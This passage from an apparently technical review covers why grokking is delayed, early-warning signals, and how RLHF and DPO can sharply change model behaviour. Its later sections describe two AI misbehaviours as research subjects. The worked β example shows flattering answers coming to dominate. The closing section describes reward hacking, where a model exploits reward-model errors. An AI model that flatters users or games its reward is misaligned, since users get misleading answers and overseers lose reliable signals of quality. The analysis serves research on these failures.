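For an idealised version of the network, they proved that the cancellation leaves each answer c with a score that, up to a constant factor, starts at −1 and gains p/2 if c equals a + b, p/4 if it equals 2a and another p/4 if it equals 2b, all modulo p. In the example with p = 7, the correct answer 2 scores 2.5. The answers 3 and 1, which are twice 5 and twice 4, score 0.75, and all others score −1. The vote therefore leaves two wrong answers with raised scores, and the network's weights must grow until the correct answer's lead is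 decisive.

A ReLU unit's response is the sum of ½x and ½|x|. The theory also predicts that the ½x parts cancel across neurons, so only the ½|x| parts should matter. He and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU units in a trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is no better than guessing among 23 answers.

Each neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues proved that if these weights are small and the neurons square their inputs, the frequencies in a neuron grow independently. A frequency grows faster the stronger it already is and the better the phases of the neuron's input and output weights match, so one with a small initial advantage can come to dominate the neuron. This could be why the networks of Nanda and colleagues ended up with different frequencies for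 different seeds, although the proof does not cover transformers.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that this analysis breaks the weights down into frequencies from the start, and so assumes that frequencies are relevant to the task. A network can use frequencies to solve modular addition, but that does not explain why training leads the network to use them. The paper instead uses the statistics of the training data to derive which frequencies come to dominate.

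### A different order of events

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained their network on 75% of the table with strong weight decay. This run also had three stages, which differ from those of Nanda and colleagues. In the first, memorisation, all the frequencies in each neuron grew, at different speeds. In the second, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. In the third, from about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and accuracy rose slowly to 100%.

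The overall size of the weights was still increasing while the test loss dropped. In the transformer, the overall size had been decreasing since memorisation ended, and most of the circuit was in place before the test loss dropped. In both cases the network changes gradually before it fully generalises, but a long, separate stage of circuit formation may occur only in some settings.

Ordinary test accuracy is also misleading in this experiment. The network adds the representations of its two inputs, so it gives the same answer for 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and memorising one is enough to get both right. With 75% of the table in the training set, about three quarters of the test pairs with two different numbers also appear there in reverse order. He and colleagues therefore checked the remaining test pairs separately, and found that the network failed completely on them after memorisation.

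### Signals that come before the jump

Several researchers have looked for early signs of grokking that do not require knowledge of the circuit:

- **Spectral entropy.** *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* measures how evenly activity in the last layer before the output varies across its d possible directions. If direction i accounts for a share qᵢ of the variation, the measure is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ / log d. It is 1 for an even spread and 0 if all the variation lies along one direction.
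- **Class separation.** Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, uses the same layer but only held-out examples. The signal is the average squared distance between the centres of different answers' examples, divided by the average squared scatter around each centre.
- **Commutator defect.** Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, takes one gradient step on each of two small batches, then repeats this from the same checkpoint in the opposite order. The signal is the distance between the two resulting sets of weights, relative to the size of the steps. It is zero if the order makes no difference.
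- **Synergy.** Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, estimate how much information neurons carry jointly beyond what they carry separately.

| Signal | Reported result | When the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral entropy | Fell before the jump in 10 of 10 runs, by 1,020 steps on average | Afterwards, on recorded runs |
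| Class separation | Rose before the jump in 8 of 8 runs, by 950 steps on average | Mostly afterwards, with a threshold fixed in advance; during training with three seeds |
| Commutator defect | Rose before the jump in 11 of 12 runs on one task and at least 14 of 15 on another | Afterwards, with a threshold from earlier work |
| Synergy | Peaked early in settings that later grokked | Afterwards, in a few settings |

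Only Golwala used a signal during training. When class separation reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, the program changed the training settings. Raising the learning rate fivefold moved the average jump from step 5,567 to step 4,900, and cutting weight decay to a tenth delayed it to step 16,267. The signal therefore worked without hindsight in these runs. But Golwala did not make the same changes at other times, so the experiment does not show that their timing mattered.

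The lead of 950 steps also depends on defining the jump as the point where held-out accuracy passes 95%. In a separate set of five runs, accuracy 200 steps after the signal was between 32% and 37% in three runs, 99% in another and 7% in the fifth. Guessing would give about 1%. The signal therefore often came when accuracy was already rising or about to rise. With 40% of the table in the training set, the signal came 500 steps after the jump.

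The paper proposes a critical spectral entropy of 0.609, but this is the average entropy at the moment of the jump in the finished runs. In a repetition with five seeds, three networks generalised while their entropy was still above this value. The researchers also fitted a forecasting formula to nine runs and used it to predict the tenth. They put the 95% margin of error at about 6,000 steps in either direction, when the average run generalised at step 14,360. A fall in entropy doesn't guarantee generalisation. In a network without attention, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet the network had not generalised after 80,000 steps. Its activity showed almost no trace of the circular frequencies, whereas in the transformers these became stronger as entropy fell.

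Xu's signal often comes very early but is little help in predicting how much later the network will generalise. In the SCAN task, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In three runs with the same settings, the signal appeared at step 1,000 in one and step 1,500 in the other two. The first network generalised at step 1,800, and the others at steps 4,000 and 16,000. Another SCAN run grokked without any signal. The defect must rise at least tenfold to meet the threshold, but in Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic it rose 30- to 50-fold even in networks that did not grok.

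Xu also tested whether the defect helps cause grokking. Suppressing the weight changes associated with it delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. Increasing the defect by adding noise sped up grokking by about 32% on SCAN and 40% on a task about nested brackets, but had no effect on modular arithmetic. Xu measured a second signal, the share of all weight movement along one main direction. It began to fall before the jump on the bracket task, but on SCAN it was still rising after the network had generalised.

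Clauw and colleagues saw an early peak in synergy at two strengths of weight decay that led to grokking, and lower synergy at two much higher strengths that did not. They say they need more models and statistical tests to confirm the link.

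## Why the jump in grokking comes so late

A network that has memorised its training examples already has a training loss close to zero. A theory of grokking therefore has to explain both why the network goes on to learn a rule and why this takes so long. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, some of which explain only one of the two.

### Memorising costs more as the data grow

For every possible answer, a network computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

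probability of answer c = e^(z_c) / (sum of e^(z_k) over all answers k)

Once the correct answer has the highest logit on every training example, larger logits still lower the loss by making the network more confident. They usually require larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this trade-off favours "efficient" circuits, which produce large logits from small weights. If the circuit for the general rule is more efficient than the memorising one, training can lower both the loss and the weight penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

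On this account, grokking needs a circuit that generalises and that is more efficient, but slower to learn, than one that memorises. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are enough by simulating two lookup tables, a general one that was correct on every input and a memorising one that was correct only on the training examples. The strength of each table was the product of two trainable numbers, so a small starting value delayed its growth, as in the two-weight network. The simulation grokked. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables grew equally fast, it fell without a delay.

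A rule should be more efficient on large datasets because it already covers any new example, while memorising needs extra weight for each one. Suppose that, for logits of a given size, the rule needs 200 units of weight and memorising needs 0.2 units per example. Memorising then needs less weight for datasets under 1,000 examples, and the rule needs less for larger ones. The researchers call this crossing point the critical dataset size.

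They measured how large the weights had to be for memorising and for the general rule, using separate transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Some networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise. Others trained on so much of the addition table that over 95% of the size of their logits came from the circular frequencies of the general rule. To produce logits of the same size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the networks that used the rule did not. The weight size needed varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorising networks needed smaller weights than some networks that used the rule.

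The theory also predicted two behaviours that nobody had reported before. The first is ungrokking, in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising if it continues training on a subset below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table and then on subsets of different sizes. Below a narrow range of subset sizes, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As the theory predicts, the strength of weight decay hardly affected where this happened, because weight decay does not change which circuit is more efficient. The subsets contained no new examples, so the network cannot have lost the rule through interference from new material.

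The second is semi-grokking, a late jump to middling accuracy when the two circuits are about equally efficient. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it. The researchers trained 200 networks, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at least six ended at middling accuracy. One example reached 83%. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training data) before generalising fully, so some of the six might have done the same with more training.

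Ungrokking is strong evidence for the theory because Varma and colleagues used the theory to predict several details of ungrokking. But the theory depends on weight decay, and Power and colleagues saw grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is also biased towards efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay is. They don't say why the general circuit develops more slowly, so their theory explains the switch better than it explains why the switch happens so late.

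### How long the weights take to shrink

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, try to calculate the delay. They use the same idea as the norm-hierarchy theory of shortcuts, namely that weight decay slowly moves the network from a solution with large weights to one with small weights. If V is the squared norm of the weights, the delay should be of the order of

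(1 / (ηλ)) × ln(V after memorising / V after generalising)

where η is the step size and λ is now the strength of weight decay.

In the paper's basic experiment, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 97 from half the table, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. The squared norm was about 3,900 after memorisation and, according to one of the paper's plots, about 300 after generalisation. The logarithm of that ratio, 13, is 2.56, so the formula predicts a delay of about 2,560 steps. The actual delay averaged 1,000 steps over ten runs. The measured rate of shrinkage, 0.14% per step, lowers the estimate to about 1,830. The paper's own estimate is 1,251 steps, which at that rate implies a norm ratio of about 6, not 13.

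The law is only meant to hold up to a constant factor, and it gets the order of magnitude right, but it does not explain the differences between the ten runs. The correlation between their predicted and observed delays is only about 0.02, although the recorded times are multiples of 200 steps, which limits the comparison. Truong and colleagues also interpret the measured shrinkage as faster than weight decay alone would produce, and credit the optimiser, AdamW. But reducing every weight by 0.1% reduces the sum of their squares by about 0.2%, so the measured rate is slower than weight decay alone.

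Across 293 runs, the researchers report that the delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay and to the step size. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found weaker effects. This study, from the proceedings of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tried 384 combinations of settings for networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. A formula fitted to those runs can be compared with the delay law:

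| Setting doubled | Delay according to the norm law | Time to generalise in Kataria's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 50% shorter | 36% shorter |
| Step size | 50% shorter | 29% shorter |
| Share of the table used for training | Changes only through the norms | 76% shorter |
| Network width | Changes only through the norms | 17% shorter |

Kataria's times include the steps needed to memorise, so the columns are not quite comparable, and the fitted formula explains only 73% of the variation. Still, the amount of data matters far more than a law based on the speed of shrinking alone would predict. Kataria also tracked the norm, the square root of V, in 20 runs. In all 14 runs with a noticeable delay, the norm fell between memorisation and generalisation, to a median of 42% of its earlier value. The norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would generalise, but networks whose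 norm shrank faster tended to generalise earlier.

In some simple models, shrinking weights fully explain the delay. Leon (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, describes a proof for ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay, when there are more weights than training examples. Some combinations of weights then affect predictions on new data but not on the training data. The training loss leaves these combinations at their random starting values, and only weight decay removes them, slowly. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a similar sequence in more general models, where training fits the data quickly and then slowly reduces the norm of the weights.

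### Features that change late

A network can fit its training examples without changing its features much. If its weights move only slightly, its output is close to a linear function of those movements:

output ≈ starting output + (starting gradient of the output) × (change in the weights)

In lazy training, a network combines the features it had at its random start, whereas in rich training it changes those features to suit the task. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that grokking happens when a network starts lazily, fits the training set with poor features and only later learns good ones.

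They tested this on a task where the correct output is half the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. The number of examples needed to learn it is on the order of D² for a lazy network, but only D for a network that learns features. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constant factors. Between these two amounts, the network can generalise only if its features change. The test loss first rose as the network was fitting a linear function of the inputs, and fell later when the weights began to line up with the correct sum.

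Kumar and colleagues adjusted the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. With a large α, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly change (known as lazy training) and the delay grows. With a small α, the weights must move further and the delay disappears. Adjusting α alone also eliminated grokking in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues and in a network trained on handwritten digits. Earlier researchers had induced grokking by enlarging the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues explain this by showing that large starting weights make training lazier, as a large α does.

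Their networks used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the norm of the weights increased during training. The experiment with the squared sum appears to be a counterexample to the claim in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, as far as its authors know, tasks with numerical targets cannot produce grokking without weight decay.

An advantage of this theory is that one setting can create or remove the delay in several kinds of network. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, also report faster grokking when they add a loss term that aligns the network's response with its training inputs. However, Kumar and colleagues do not derive how many steps or examples the transition takes, and they say optimisers such as Adam remain poorly understood in this respect.

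### When the softmax runs out of precision

If weight decay is not necessary in principle, its importance in so many experiments needs another explanation. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace this importance to the softmax. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct logit leads by 5. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−5)), about 0.0067. Doubling both logits cuts the loss to 0.000045 without changing the answer. The researchers found that after memorisation, the gradient points largely in directions that just scale up the logits. Training therefore makes the network more confident in its existing answers, which delays generalisation.

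Eventually the lead grows too large for the computer's arithmetic. The usual 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits, so once the lead passes about 16, adding e^(−lead) to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then zero, and the example no longer produces a gradient for the correct answer. With 64-bit numbers, this happens at a lead of about 36. Prieto and colleagues call this failure softmax collapse. In networks trained on modular addition without weight decay, test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse began. The collapse came earlier with less precise numbers and smaller training sets, sometimes before the network had made any progress on unseen pairs.

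They tested both parts of the explanation by intervening:

- They replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, equal to z + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − z) for negative ones. Networks that had been stuck now grokked without weight decay, while their weights grew substantially.
- They removed the part of each gradient that only scales up the logits. The networks then generalised quickly, without the usual delay.
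- They set the gradients for the correct answers to zero artificially. This stopped generalisation in much the same way as the collapse.

The delay also depended on how the inputs were encoded. The standard network receives each number as a separate symbol, which makes memorising easy. When the researchers gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead, accuracy on training and test pairs rose together.

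These interventions explain why networks without weight decay so often get stuck, and they identify one cause of the delay. They do not explain where the general rule comes from, since removing the obstacle only helps if the rest of the gradient leads towards that rule. Kumar and colleagues also saw grokking with a squared-error loss, which does not use a softmax, so the delay must have other causes.

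### Noise that frees a trapped network

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (June 2026) proposed that the jump comes late because the network is stuck behind a barrier. They studied linear networks with three layers of weights and a penalty on the squared weights. If a feature depends on one weight in each layer and all three equal 0.1, their product is only 0.001, while each squared weight is 0.01. Starting to learn the feature therefore raises the penalty more than it reduces the error. The state without the feature is metastable, meaning that small changes to the weights make the network worse off even though a better state exists further away.

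The noise from random training batches can eventually carry the network over the barrier. By analogy with molecules that react when heat pushes them over an energy barrier, the waiting time should follow

ln(waiting time) = constant + c × (batch size / learning rate)

where c depends on the height of the barrier. If this second term multiplies the wait by 10, doubling the batch size raises the factor to 100.

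Ersoy and Wiesner first trained networks under a penalty strong enough to make them lose one or both of the task's two features, then weakened the penalty and continued training. Networks with one feature took about 5,500 epochs to recover the other, and those with none took more than 10,000 to recover both. The logarithm of the waiting time closely followed the predicted straight line. But they varied only the learning rate and kept the batch size at 64, so they did not test the predicted effect of batch size.

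In another experiment, the researchers trained a trapped network on 25 examples. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. The network could not memorise the examples, because their outputs contained random noise that a linear function could not fit. They conclude that grokking does not need memorisation. But this conclusion depends on a broad definition of grokking, since the training error also stayed on a plateau and fell at the same time as the test error. Networks that started from ordinary random weights reached the best state in about 10 epochs, so the experiment shows that a trap can cause a long delay, but not that such traps occur in normal training.

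There is also direct evidence against noise as the general cause. Kataria's networks and those of Prieto and colleagues grokked even though they trained on the whole training set at every step, which eliminates batch noise.

### Grokking outside neural networks

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking without a neural network or gradient descent. They used a kernel machine, which predicts the answer for a new example from its similarity to the training examples. By itself, it cannot learn features. The researchers therefore repeated three steps:

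1. Fit the training examples exactly by solving a system of equations.
2. Measure which directions in the input affect the predictions most, averaged over the training examples.
3. Rescale the inputs to emphasise those directions, and fit again.

On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and the test loss hardly changed. Accuracy then rose rapidly to 100%. The error on the correct answer's output was also flat before the jump, so the plateau did not come from averaging over many answers or from an all-or-nothing score. Meanwhile, the emphasised directions steadily developed a regular pattern that matches the wrap-around of modular arithmetic. An ordinary kernel machine given random features with this pattern learned the task easily.

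This experiment isolates feature learning better than any experiment on a neural network can, because everything else restarts from an exact fit in each round. It shows that gradually improving features can be enough to cause a late jump, even if the training loss doesn't fall.

If a jump in accuracy counts as grokking, it can happen even without feature learning. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, another method based on similarity between examples. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai warn in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (2023) that the jump in linear networks may be an artefact of the accuracy measure.

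A model by Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, shows how this can happen. It sorts numbers into two classes with a threshold b. The positive class lies above ε and the negative class below −ε. Without weight penalties, gradient descent moves the threshold smoothly from its start b₀ towards the average m of the training inputs, and the test error reaches zero at time

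t = ln[(b₀ − m) / (ε − m)]

If b₀ = 1, ε = 0.1, m = 0.09 and the smallest positive training example is 0.3, the threshold passes that example at t ≈ 1.5. The training error is zero from then on, but the test error reaches zero only at t ≈ 4.5. The model keeps the same kind of solution throughout, and the length of the delay depends on m. If m is 0.0999, the test error reaches zero at t ≈ 9.1, and if m exceeds 0.1, it never does.

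Taken together, the counterexamples rule out each proposed ingredient as a universal requirement:

| Ingredient | Where grokking occurred without it |
|---|---|
| Weight decay and shrinking weights | Networks of Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues, whose weights grew |
| Softmax | Squared-error training by Kumar and colleagues |
| Batch noise | Full-batch training by Prieto and colleagues and Kataria |
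| Gradient descent | Kernel machines of Mallinar and colleagues |
| Feature learning | Threshold model of Žunkovič and Ilievski |
| Memorisation | Trapped linear networks of Ersoy and Wiesner |

The first four rows are the most convincing. The last two are relevant only if a threshold effect or a release from a deliberate trap counts as grokking. A network can also generalise without giving up what it memorised. Leon describes an experiment in which a network fitted deliberately wrong training labels, then reached nearly optimal accuracy on new examples while still reproducing the wrong labels.

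In all these cases, the model fits the training data quickly, and a slower process then improves its answers to new examples. The cause of the slowness differs from case to case. In the usual setup of modular arithmetic, softmax and a small training set, weight decay matters because it limits the size of the logits and penalises memorised solutions. It does not necessarily have the same role in other cases of delay.

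### Is it a true phase transition?

Physicists distinguish two main types of transition. In a first-order transition, two states can coexist at the boundary and the system jumps from one to the other. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (March 2026) uses the share of the addition table available for training as the control parameter. Its order parameter compares how much the network's internal activity varies along its five strongest directions with how much it varies along the others. The main experiment covered 13 prime moduli and ten training shares, with 50 seeds for each combination. The Binder curves for different moduli crossed near a share of 0.39. In a second experiment, with moduli up to 397 and more closely spaced shares, they crossed at about 0.42, with much less scatter.

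The researchers found that a power law fitted the fluctuation peaks better than a formula that levels off, which counts against a smooth crossover. The difference in AIC, a standard score for comparing fits, was 11.4 in the first experiment and 16.8 in the second. The latter corresponds to odds of roughly 4,400 to 1 for the power law, but only against the one levelling-off formula they tried. For the two largest moduli, the Binder curve had a negative minimum, which is a sign of a first-order transition. But the final states of the 50 seeds did not form the two separate groups that coexisting states would produce, so the type of transition remains undecided.

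This test concerns which networks end up generalising as the training share changes, not whether the jump during a single run is a phase transition. It is closer to the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues than to the delay before generalisation. Each run ended after at most 40,000 steps, so a network that would have generalised later counts as one that did not.

Other researchers reach different answers with different variables:

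- Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel studied two-layer networks that had trained long enough to reach equilibrium. According to Leon, some neurons abruptly switched from a general state to one specialised for the task, which they interpret as a first-order transition.
- Žunkovič and Ilievski treat training time as the control parameter. In their solvable models the test error falls continuously to zero, so the transition is continuous.
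- Zhang, Shang and colleagues compare grokking with glass, which cools too quickly to form a crystal and then relaxes slowly. As Leon recounts, they estimated how many weight settings share a given training loss and test accuracy. Training quickly reached a memorising state that few settings share, then drifted towards more numerous settings that generalise. They found no barrier between the two, which conflicts with a strict first-order transition. Their own optimiser removed most of the delay without constraining the norm of the weights.
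- *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* measures how far disturbances spread through the gradients. How this spread grows with network size changes when the network learns. But its main task has only four examples and no held-out set, so it shows abrupt learning rather than delayed generalisation.

The glass interpretation and the finite-size result may be compatible. Even if there is a sharp boundary between training shares that allow generalisation and those that do not, a network on the generalising side could still get there by a slow drift without a barrier.

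Kataria's study suggests a boundary in weight decay instead. Nearly all networks generalised when weight decay was at least 1.0, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below a critical value near 1.0, in which case longer training would not help. The data do not establish this, because many networks did generalise below that value and all runs stopped after 150,000 steps. Power and colleagues trained a transformer on the same division task without weight decay, and it needed nearly a million steps to generalise. Kataria's boundary may therefore partly separate networks that generalise quickly from those that generalise slowly.

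### How far this reaches language models

A language model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to grok, because nearly every training example is new to it. Likewise, Kumar and colleagues note that training and test loss fall together when data are unlimited. Repeated data make grokking more plausible, and developers now often reuse high-quality texts because the supply is limited.

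In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied such repetition in models with 100 million weights. They found that a model largely forgets a specific text after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training. They then trained models repeatedly on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, mixed with different amounts of web text, and tested them on separate mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell. It peaked after about 30 passes when each pass included 0.05 billion tokens of web text, and after about 175 when each included 0.8 billion. This is the reverse of grokking, since the models generalised first and overfitted later. The paper cites work by Li and colleagues that identifies phases of memorisation, generalisation and grokking from the validation loss of language models, but its own models showed no late recovery.

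Varma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect smoother behaviour in realistic training. Their explanation of the sharp jump requires one group of circuits that memorises quickly and another that generalises slowly, with nothing in between. Language involves many skills, such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, whose circuits probably differ widely in speed and efficiency. A large model might still grok a single skill with few, often repeated examples, but this would hardly affect the average loss. Varma and colleagues also suggest that circuit efficiency could explain why weight decay preserves in-context learning in some small transformers that otherwise come to rely on stored answers.

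People also use the word "grokking" for reinforcement learning runs in which a language model earns almost no reward for a long time and then improves rapidly. This pattern has a simpler possible cause. Suppose a single adjustable number determines the model's probability p of solving a task, through the usual S-shaped function that keeps p between 0 and 1, and a solution earns a reward of 1. Gradient ascent on the expected reward then gives

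dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

If the model's probability of success on each attempt, p, starts at 0.001, it takes about 1,000 units of time to reach 0.1, but only about 27 more to reach 0.9. At p = 0.001, a batch of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing at least one success, so most updates contain no information about how to succeed.

In this calculation, the jump comes late because the model learns from its successes, which are rare at first. No memorised solution delays it. The plateau resembles the one before induction heads form, when performance on the training task is also poor. Such a run would be grokking in the original sense only if the model already earned high rewards on its training problems while still failing on new ones.

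## How learning to imitate preferences changes a model abruptly

After learning to predict text, a language model usually goes through further training that shapes how it answers people. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to reproduce example answers, and preference tuning trains it on comparisons in which a person or another model picked the better of two answers. Either stage can change a model's behaviour considerably with little training. Researchers have rarely tracked these changes closely enough to tell whether they are abrupt, and have done so even less often for changes inside the network.

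### Reward models, RLHF and DPO

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a single number, its reward. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe the usual way to train one. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

When two answers have equal rewards, the model predicts a 50% probability that the rater will prefer the first. That probability rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the rater's actual choice, so training raises the rewards of chosen answers relative to rejected ones.

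Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a model in place of human raters. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, divide it into three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model on human comparisons, and reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually keeps the model close to a reference model, typically the one that came out of fine-tuning. If π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's, training tries to maximise

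average reward − β × average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

where both averages are over the model's own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relationship in reverse and needs no separate reward model. It treats β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the reward that the language model implicitly gives to an answer, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, explain. Putting this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss for each pair of answers:

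loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The difference in the outer brackets is the preference margin. Training increases it by making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

### A smooth setting with a steep response

Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 1% of its answers, and flattering answers have a reward 1 higher than all others. The formula for the best model then gives these shares:

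| β | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% |
| 0.3 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.15 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Halving β from 0.3 to 0.15 turns flattery from an occasional response into the usual one, although the rewards stay the same. The odds of a flattering answer, e^(1/β)/99, grow exponentially with 1/β. The odds between two Bayesian solutions reversed within a narrow range of dataset sizes for a similar reason.

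The rarer an answer is at the start, the more abruptly it takes over as β falls. For flattering answers to rise from 10% to 90% of the total, β must fall by a factor of 2.8 if they make up 1% of the reference model's answers, but only by a factor of 1.4 if they make up one in a million. Preference data are unlikely to include such rare answers, so the reward model's scores for them are largely guesswork.

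The formula describes the model that training would ideally reach at each value of β. It does not describe training steps or circuits, and a network could follow the curve just by strengthening a tendency it already has. A steep change in answers is therefore not evidence that the network has reorganised internally.

Here, a larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same formula but defines β the other way round, so that a larger β means stronger optimisation.

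### A sweep of β in three language models

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for abrupt changes by running DPO at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1 on three models with about 7 billion weights each: Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Every run started from a fresh copy of the model and lasted 200 steps. Pollanen then tested the models on 14 short questions about logic, arithmetic, output format, negation and resistance to false claims. A positive score means the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, after adjusting for length.

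In the main series of runs, Mistral-7B had a positive average score on logic at only three values of β. The last column below shows the preference margin divided by β, an estimate of how far the model moved from its reference, assuming the reported margin is the one in the DPO loss.

| β | Logic score | Preference margin | Margin divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 | 1.4 | 2,800 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 | 6.7 | 1,120 |
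| 0.008 | +0.16 | 7.3 | 910 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 | 5.0 | 560 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 | 5.3 | 530 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 | 4.5 | 375 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 | 4.5 | 300 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 | 8.3 | 83 |

Training also became smoother at the edge of this band, where the average step-to-step change in the margin fell by 37% between β = 0.008 and β = 0.009. Pollanen calls the pattern a phase transition in an operational sense and makes no claim about critical exponents or mechanisms.

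The band is weak evidence of a transition. The logic score averages only three questions, and at β = 0.010 the model got two of them wrong, with scores of −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. Pollanen measured the variation between random seeds at β = 0.006, where the logic score had a standard deviation of about 0.13. The positive scores in the band, from 0.04 to 0.16, are at most slightly larger than that. The score for output format changed far more, but well outside the band, falling from +4.44 at β = 0.0005 to −0.62 at β = 0.001.

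The other two models showed no such band. LLaMA-2-7B had negative logic scores throughout, and Qwen-1.5-7B changed gradually. In LLaMA-2-7B, the preference margin and the logic score correlated at −0.91 across the 13 runs, so choosing the run with the largest margin would tend to select one with worse logic. But Pollanen also describes this model's logic as "frozen", which suggests that the correlation reflects small differences in logic score.

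A second experiment tested whether the route to a given β matters. One set of Mistral-7B runs trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 and reached an average logic score of +0.29. Another set trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02, then 200 more at β = 0.01, and ended at −0.12. With five seeds per route, a paired t-test gave p = 0.032. A Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs, because every seed scored lower on the second route.

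Pollanen interprets this as hysteresis, a lasting effect of earlier conditions, and argues that a scoring artefact cannot explain it because both routes had the same final β and the same test. However, the second route also had twice as much training, and without runs that spend all 400 steps at β = 0.01, the extra steps cannot be ruled out as the cause. Results also vary greatly with the seed. At β = 0.01, the score for resisting false claims was +1.25 in the main series but averaged −0.75 over the five runs on the first route, which had the same length and settings.

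A further problem is that Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger "alignment pressure", even though it lets the model reach the same margin with less movement from the reference model. In the formula for the implicit reward, a margin of 1 requires a change of 100 in the log-probability ratio at β = 0.01 but only 10 at β = 0.1. The last column of the table also suggests that the runs with the largest β stayed closest to the reference. A larger β multiplies the gradient too, which could make it act like pressure early in a short run, but the AdamW optimiser largely cancels such scaling. The paper later suggests that above the band, the pull towards the reference may dominate and constrain the updates. If so, the second route began under the tighter constraint, and its lower score is not evidence of damage from too much optimisation.

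### When a reward model can be fooled

Reward hacking occurs when a language model earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward model. Miao and colleagues describe its typical course in RLHF. At first, the reward and the actual quality of the answers improve together. Later, the model increasingly exploits these errors, and its answers become repetitive or overly cautious.

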